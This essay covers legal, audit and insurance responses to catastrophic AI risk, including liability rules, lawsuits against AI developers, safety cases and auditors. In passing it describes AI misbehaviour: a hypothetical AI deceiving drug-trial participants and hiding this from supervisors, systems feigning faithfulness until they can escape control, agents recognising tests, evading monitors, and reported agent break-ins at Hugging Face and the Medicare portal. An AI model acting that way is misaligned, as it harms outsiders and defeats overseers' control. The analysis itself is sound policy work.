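Suppose someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills a million people. Survivors could sue the developer for negligence, the usual basis for accident claims in American law. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injuries, and that they suffered damage a court can compensate.

Duty is probably the easiest step. People generally owe a duty of care to anyone their conduct could foreseeably hurt, although courts are more hesitant to find one when a criminal does the actual harm. Executives at several AI companies have publicly warned of attacks of this kind, and a plaintiff's lawyer would read those warnings to the jury if a developer claimed that it did not foresee the attack.

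Breach is much harder. American judges often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the size of the reduction. Say that the pandemic costs $1 trillion and that the developer left out a safeguard costing $500 million. It was negligent if the safeguard would have cut the chance of the pandemic by more than one in 2,000. Experts who disagree about the whole risk by a factor of ten or more are unlikely to agree about that. *Unsettled Law* (2024) expects it to be exceedingly difficult to tell at trial whether a developer was negligent. A jury might fall back on comparing the developer with its competitors, which would make a careless company look careful if all the others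 were careless too. (Hand had ruled in an earlier case that a whole industry can be negligent, so the comparison would not be conclusive.)

To prove causation, the survivors would have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model. The attacker might also have used textbooks, a laboratory course and three other models. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have kept the conversations, but nobody has a record of what an attacker did with a downloaded copy. Survivors could instead argue that the model was a faulty product, but according to *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024), they would still struggle to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Causation might be simpler to prove in a loss-of-control case, because a company whose own agent did the harm could not blame a criminal.

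Damages are the main difficulty in applying liability law to a catastrophe. Before it happens, nobody has been injured, and courts rarely compensate people for a risk alone. Afterwards, the developer cannot pay in full. For example, if a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.2% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm to others, the expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 0.2% of $50 billion, or $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would spend at most $100 million to remove the risk, a twentieth of the expected harm to others.

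### Strict liability and near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes ways around two of these problems. He begins with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way. Courts would not have to decide what careful AI engineering looks like. Weil adds that developers would have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas negligence law only requires them to adopt well-established ones.

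Under strict liability, the survivors would not have to prove breach, but they would still have to prove causation. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that foreseeability would still matter too, because the law has to recognise an activity as dangerous before it can apply strict liability. Whichever liability rule applies, a bankrupt company could not pay the damages.

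Weil would address bankruptcy by making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the company would pay each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter.

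American law makes this difficult. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, though Weil notes that state courts or legislators could change that. The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. If the award were nine times the compensation, the company would pay $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion. An earlier ruling lets judges consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil. But in 2007 the Court told juries not to punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

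Weil accepts that a jury would struggle to estimate the 0.2%. He replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is true, but a regulator can require better locks on a server without agreeing on an estimate. In Weil's scheme, a jury that chose 0.4% instead of 0.2% would add $2 billion to the damages.

The scheme also depends on near misses. If only one in ten deployments that dangerous led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to deter the company equally, and the company might go bankrupt after all. The most dangerous systems might not give any warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes how a system that understood its situation better could serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead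 to lawsuits without reducing the large risk, a problem raised in discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. The suggested remedy was to set higher punitive damages for failures whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal was the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but it injured nobody and did little damage, so a court would have almost no compensation to add punitive damages to. A duty to report incidents would work better in a case like this.

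Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that lawsuits should have an important but secondary role, and that governments should prefer regulation if they have to choose between the two. Weil thinks regulators know too little about the technology to write good rules, but he agrees that liability has gaps. It cannot easily reach developers abroad, and it does little for "public good problems", such as research that would make every company's systems safer but no single company has enough reason to fund.

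### Other ways to share the cost

Other lawyers have focused on who pays when one company cannot. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford. Five companies with $50 billion each could pay $250 billion, only a quarter of the damage in Weil's catastrophe. The better reason for the plan is that it would make each company want to know what the others were doing. Careful companies would object, however, to paying for damage that others caused.

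*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes modeling AI liability on nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophic accidents, up to a fixed limit. The limit makes the risk insurable, and insolvency already limits what a company can pay. Weil rejects the model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI system, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

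Legislators could also change what must be proved in court and who must prove it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes reforms that would make courts presume an AI system was defective unless the developer showed otherwise. That would help claimants who cannot inspect a model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers criminal penalties without proof of intent or negligence, like those for chemical manufacturers that pollute a river. The threat of conviction might deter a developer with no money left to lose, but an executive could be convicted despite taking every known precaution.

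### Whom do liability rules protect?

Proposals about liability usually help the people who make them. In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for liability when clinical AI goes wrong, which it presents as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". Since 2019 the AMA has held that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures, and that anyone who forces doctors to use an AI system should be liable for the results. It has also said that doctors' own liability for using AI should be limited.

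There is a good argument for most of this, since a developer knows more about its system's faults than a family doctor does and is better able to fix them. But the same rules would save doctors money, and limiting doctors' liability could leave patients with less protection when a doctor overlooks an obvious mistake by the AI. One way to judge such a proposal is by whether it puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm. Making developers liable for hidden faults does this, but a general limit on doctors' liability does not.

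Lawyers have a financial interest too. American lawyers who represent injured people often take about a third of what their clients win, which in Weil's example would be roughly $670 million. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislators could send a share of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, which would reduce this problem.

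### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to act before a catastrophe happens, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

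They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. This avoids part of the damages problem, because the groups want an order and not compensation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
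- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health, safety or property of the community. As evidence, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and an AI model's false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That November, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

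The groups want the judge to bar the five developers from building or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. A second order would stop AI systems from doing or directing research into more capable systems without human direction.

The advocacy groups first have to show that they have the right to sue. A private group can use this law only if it has lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. An earlier case brought by doctors supports their argument. In 2023 California's highest court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to Aetna's policy.

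The orders will be harder to win. Hacking is already a crime, so the groups have a fairly conventional argument about that. But no California law forbids AI systems from improving themselves, and the companies can point out that legislators chose to require safety reports instead of banning their work. The judge would also need a way to tell whether one system is "more capable" than another if it is better at mathematics but worse at writing. And the break-ins might justify an order to secure the agents without justifying a freeze on all progress. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the groups have strong evidence of real safety problems but a much weaker case for the order they want. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were also cautious about suing to prevent a disaster.

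By 13 November no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled. A case that gets past the early stages could produce evidence even if it fails, because the groups' lawyers could then demand internal documents. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of such documents public.

Government lawyers may have a better chance than nonprofits. California's attorney general can sue under the same law without having lost money. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face had already given the company a reason to pause, so Florida's lawsuit may not have caused the pause. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking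 an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values.

Lawyers can also sue to speed AI up. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down together. If the users win, companies that want a joint slowdown would need legislators to permit it.

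### Could the World Court answer a question about AI?

The International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion on AI if it received a legal question from a body entitled to ask it. In 1996, the Court declined the World Health Organization's request for an opinion on nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the agency's remit, but it answered a similar request from the UN General Assembly. The table gives examples of possible questions about AI.

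| Who wants an answer | Can it ask? | A question that might work |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Yes, on any legal question | What must governments do to stop AI developers on their territory from seriously harming other countries? |
| World Health Organization | Yes, within its work | Must a government notify the WHO if it learns that AI has helped someone make a dangerous virus? |
| International Telecommunication Union | Yes, within its work | What do telecommunications treaties require when an AI agent attacks foreign networks? |
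| A government, company or bar association | No | It has to persuade one of the bodies above |

The UN Security Council can ask too, but the United States or China could veto the request.

Climate change offers a more recent precedent than nuclear weapons. In 2019, law students in the Pacific islands began campaigning for an advisory opinion on it from the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in 2023 the General Assembly adopted the request without a vote. In July 2025 the court answered that governments must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A similar answer on AI would matter most to the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

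The judges could not say whether AI is likely to escape human control. They relied on scientific reports that governments had already accepted when they considered climate change, and AI researchers have no comparable consensus. A good question would therefore be about the care a government owes its neighbours, not the size of the risk. The Medicare break-in, which crossed a border, would be a useful example. But if the judges found only a weak duty, governments could cite their opinion as a reason to do less.

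### Whistleblowers and the bar

Lawyers can also protect the people who know most about the risks. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented some of them for free.

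California's frontier AI law has since closed part of that gap. It forbids developers from punishing an employee for reporting, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic under the law if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company.

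However, this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who found a problem, might have to rely on older laws. The law protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not to newspapers. The EU's whistleblower rules, which its AI Act extends to breaches of the act, cover contractors and sometimes protect people who go public. Lawyers could press California to do the same. They could also advise employees before they speak, since workers who report to the wrong recipient may lose the protection.

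Bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, have mostly written about how their members use AI. The American Bar Association's main ethics opinion on generative AI, from 2024, covers topics such as competence, client confidentiality and fees. Its 2023 resolution goes further and urges developers to keep AI systems under human authority, oversight and control. That would be a sensible principle for preventing a loss of control, but the association did not present it as a response to catastrophic risk. The lawyers who argued against nuclear weapons at the World Court worked mainly through a campaign group, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, rather than through bar associations.

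Bar associations could contribute more directly through their own ethics rules, because AI companies employ lawyers who may learn about a danger before the public does. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury. A 5% chance of killing everyone would probably not count as reasonably certain. California's rule is narrower and applies only if the lawyer is trying to prevent a crime. A lawyer there who learned that a company was about to release a model it could not control might have no right to warn anyone outside the company, unless the release was a crime. The state's bar could propose an exception for catastrophic risks, and California's Supreme Court could adopt it.

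## What could engineers, auditors and actuaries contribute on AI?

Lawyers usually become involved after something has gone wrong, but engineers, auditors and insurers can act sooner because some activities cannot begin without them. American cities usually require a licensed engineer to seal the drawings for a large building before they issue a permit. A company that sells shares to the public needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts, and a nuclear power station needs insurance. AI developers can train and release a model without any of these, although Illinois will require an annual safety audit from 2028.

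### A licensed engineer's signature

In March 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Texas passed a law that year requiring engineers to have a licence. To get one, an American engineer now usually needs a degree, about four years of supervised work and two exams. Engineers who seal a design are personally responsible for it and can lose their licence for negligence. When some hospitals refused its plan in 1981, the Pentagon could get round them by asking others. An employer whose engineer refuses to sign a bad design can also ask another, but that engineer would be risking their licence too.

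The system still fails when engineers sign designs without checking them. In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The fabricator proposed separate rods, which hung the lower walkway from the upper one and doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the drawings without redoing the calculation. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

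Software engineering is mostly unlicensed. The national council of US licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Nobody therefore has to sign for an AI model the way a licensed engineer has to seal the structural drawings for the data centre it runs in.

A state could require an engineer's signature for the model too, but the engineer would have little to check the model against. Building codes set the load that a walkway must carry, and engineers know the strength of steel, so they can calculate whether the walkway will hold. No similar calculation shows whether an AI model will stay within its instructions. For now, a signature would mean only that a named person had seen the test results and thought them good enough. The requirement would still be useful if it let one employee delay a release.

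### Investigating accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot require them. People who sue for damages cannot use its reports as evidence, which makes witnesses more willing to talk.

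That limit matters when a regulator hesitates. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. A month later Indonesian investigators published flight recorder data showing that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In December the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

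AI has no equivalent of the safety board. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI investigated the break-in itself. California and Illinois will collect reports of serious incidents, but both exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes slightly further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office may set rules on what information developers must provide after an incident. The office could use that power to start proper investigations.

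Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators could rerun the incident they are studying. They could put the same model in a copy of the same situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaved. This would work only if the developer had kept the model, its logs and the tools it was using, so developers would first have to be required to preserve them.

### A safety case for an AI agent

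A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and lists later uses in cars, health care and high-rise buildings. The company that wants to run the system has to make the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer checks it for flaws.

Suppose an AI developer gives its agents a million research tasks a year and claims that they will break into outsiders' computers less than once a year. It might once have argued that its models lacked the skill to do so. That argument no longer works for the best models, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The developer needs a longer argument, such as the one below, which uses invented figures.

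| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agents rarely try to break in | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | At most about 1 task in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts a year |
| A monitoring program stops most attempts | It caught 95 of 100 staged attempts | About 50 get past it |
| Network restrictions stop most of the rest | They blocked 99 of 100 forbidden connections | About one break-in every two years |

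The developer has proved its claim on paper, but the first step is the weakest. It assumes that agents behave at work as they do in tests, and models can increasingly tell the two apart. If the agents tried to break in during one real task in 100, they would succeed about five times a year. Nobody yet has a good way to rule out that rate of attempts, and more tests of the same kind would not help if the agents recognised them as tests.

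The arithmetic also holds only if the two defences fail independently. An agent clever enough to fool the monitor may also be good at getting round network restrictions. If half the attempts that got past the monitor also got past the restrictions, there would be 25 break-ins a year. The evidence for the restrictions is the strongest of the three, because security engineers have decades of experience testing networks.

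The developer would have to repeat much of this work for each new model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, none of which AI agents have. It offers reusable templates, which should save developers time but cannot supply the missing evidence.

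Governments and developers have started to use safety cases anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on them since 2024, and in January 2025 its researchers helped publish a sketch of one for a monitored AI agent. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it would review safety cases before releasing models that reached its danger thresholds, and before some large internal uses. That October, Anthropic published a similar argument about whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. The company judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not zero. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Anthropic published another such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

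A safety case can also give people false confidence that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that they had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that has already chosen a release date will be tempted to treat its own safety case the same way, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check it.

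### What the law requires of outside auditors

A useful auditor must be able to report bad news without suffering for it, see what the client would rather hide, and judge it by a standard that other auditors share. AI developers still mostly control the first two conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers give outsiders more access, they usually do so through private contracts, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

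Early versions of the California and New York laws would have required audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither final law kept the requirement. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's draft would have delayed audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business.

| Place | Outside review of the largest developers |
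|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not have an audit |
| New York, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | An independent audit every year |
| European Union | The AI Act requires developers to test their models but not to hire an auditor; the voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

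The EU code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to examine a model, which none of the three American states has arranged.

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Illinois audit requirement as unique among the states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, although the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, much as an engineer seals a drawing. The developer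 then publishes a version with its secrets removed.

The law is much weaker on standards. It requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and auditors check whether they have, but it sets no minimum for what the plan must achieve. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American campaign group ARI, makes this criticism of the California law that Illinois largely followed (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company could announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it might still pass its audit in Illinois. Accountants avoid this problem because a company cannot write its own rules for counting revenue.

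The penalties are small too. Illinois can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest of these developers, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity from an audit would probably cost a developer more.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors through two laws signed in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 2028 to set criteria for approving organisations that assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. But if someone sues a developer for harm, an audit under the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence, which gives careful developers a reason to pay for one. The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026),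 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only people on the register may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's law "describes a profession that does not exist". California will have a register of these auditors before anyone knows how to do all of their work, as Britain did for its doctors in 1858. Accountants can already check whether a company follows its own procedures, and California partly exempts them from the new rules because a state board regulates them. They cannot judge whether a model would help someone make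 a virus, so they would need to work with biologists and AI researchers.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The risk of ruin did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of Enron, a Texas energy company. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview of these laws by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, cites Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The group finds this reassuring because auditors with so much to lose should be careful, but Andersen had just as much to lose.

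In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. One of them noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account. That November, Enron admitted it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it went bankrupt. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

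Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose it, but the Houston partners who handled the account could not. AI auditors will depend even more on each client because there are so few large developers. A firm that audits five of them for equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect their work. It also took the choice of auditor away from a company's executives and gave it to a committee of outside directors. Illinois has adopted fewer of these rules. Its AI developers will choose their own auditors and can switch to more agreeable ones the next year.

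Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which the organisers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

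Illinois could copy most of this, because its emergency management agency may already charge the large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. With the legislature's approval, it could collect the audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than having a second inspector measure the smoke from the same chimney, because two AI auditors may disagree about what a test result means.

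### How actuaries price a risk

Actuaries estimate how often an insured event will happen and how much it will cost each time. Every year, American insurers must give state regulators an actuary's signed opinion on whether the insurer has set aside enough money for claims.

Suppose 10,000 companies insure themselves against mistakes by their customer service chatbots. In an average year, 2% of them make a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected annual cost per company is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000. The insurer might charge $1,400 to cover its expenses and make a profit. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer will receive about 170 to 230 claims in most years. It collects $14 million in premiums and pays out roughly $10 million.

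Now suppose that all 10,000 chatbots run on the same model, which fails everywhere at once in one year out of 50. The expected cost per company is still $1,000 a year. But the insurer pays nothing in a normal year and $500 million in a bad one. That is almost 36 years' worth of premiums, and selling more policies would only increase the payout.

Catastrophes are even harder to price because actuaries have no record of past losses. Fifty years without a catastrophe would not tell them whether the annual chance was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, since neither would be likely to produce one in that time. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the expected cost is $1 billion a year at the higher chance and $100 million at the lower one. Whichever estimate an insurer used, paying that loss would bankrupt it, because $1 trillion is roughly the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers.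 Anthropic was therefore reasonable to warn investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

The American insurance group AIG showed how badly a financial company can misjudge correlated losses. Before 2008, one of its divisions sold protection against defaults on securities made from thousands of mortgages. In August 2007, the division's head told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar. House prices then fell across the country at once, and the government had to commit about $182 billion to rescue AIG.

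### AI exclusions and AI cover in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code (quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That definition would include nearly every frontier model. One form removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from such a system.

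Insurers need permission from state regulators to use these forms, and more of them are asking for it, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports that some insurers go further and exclude any loss that involves AI. Other policies may still pay. For example, cyber or property insurance might cover a company's losses when a logistics system fails and interrupts its supplies (Jones Day, 2026).

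The exclusions are only weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, because an insurer that cannot estimate how often chatbots will defame people already has a reason to exclude that risk. But each exclusion means one fewer insurer that might have inspected the AI system and charged more to cover a dangerous one.

Some insurers sell AI cover, though Fenwick, a law firm, finds that exclusions are more common. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay if an AI tool becomes much less accurate than it was when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, checks AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures them. These insurers have a financial incentive to find faults, an incentive auditors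 often lack. But they cover business losses that they can estimate, and have much less reason to look for faults that could kill millions of people.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the public is still protected because Congress created separate cover in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nobody has created similar cover for the AI risks that insurers exclude.

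The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts available as of July 2025 to people harmed outside a plant.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under the plant's own policy | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
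| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as self-insurance by the industry, because owners pay into it only after an accident. Federal rules limit those payments to about $24.7 million per reactor a year (eCFR, 2026), so collecting the whole amount could take more than six years. The commission can suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without adequate cover.

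The scheme has paid for one serious accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled with residents. They paid about $71 million in all, about half of the $140 million then available from the first layer. A worse accident could exhaust every layer. In 2016 the Japanese government expected compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster to cost roughly $120 billion, about seven times what the American scheme could raise.

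It is much less clear that the act made plants safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site by its risk. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, roughly what a large reactor earns from a day's electricity, so a discount gives owners little reason to spend money on safety. The limit on liability also spares them most of the cost of a very large accident.

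The second layer may have done more to improve safety, because it gave every owner a stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the owners founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves uses those grades to set premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But the government also tightened its safety rules after the accident, and the owners had their own expensive reactors to protect, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

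A second layer for AI would be hard to build because there are so few developers. Five companies paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear scheme's $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers might argue over which events count as an AI incident. Radiation from a power station is easy to identify, but an attacker may have used several companies' models.

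Legislators would also need some way to stop uninsured developers from operating, since AI developers have no licence that could be revoked. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, which is close to a licence. The legislature could also require proof of insurance. Insurers would then have to inspect the developers' systems and decide how much cover to offer, even if the policies paid for only the first few hundred million dollars of a catastrophe.
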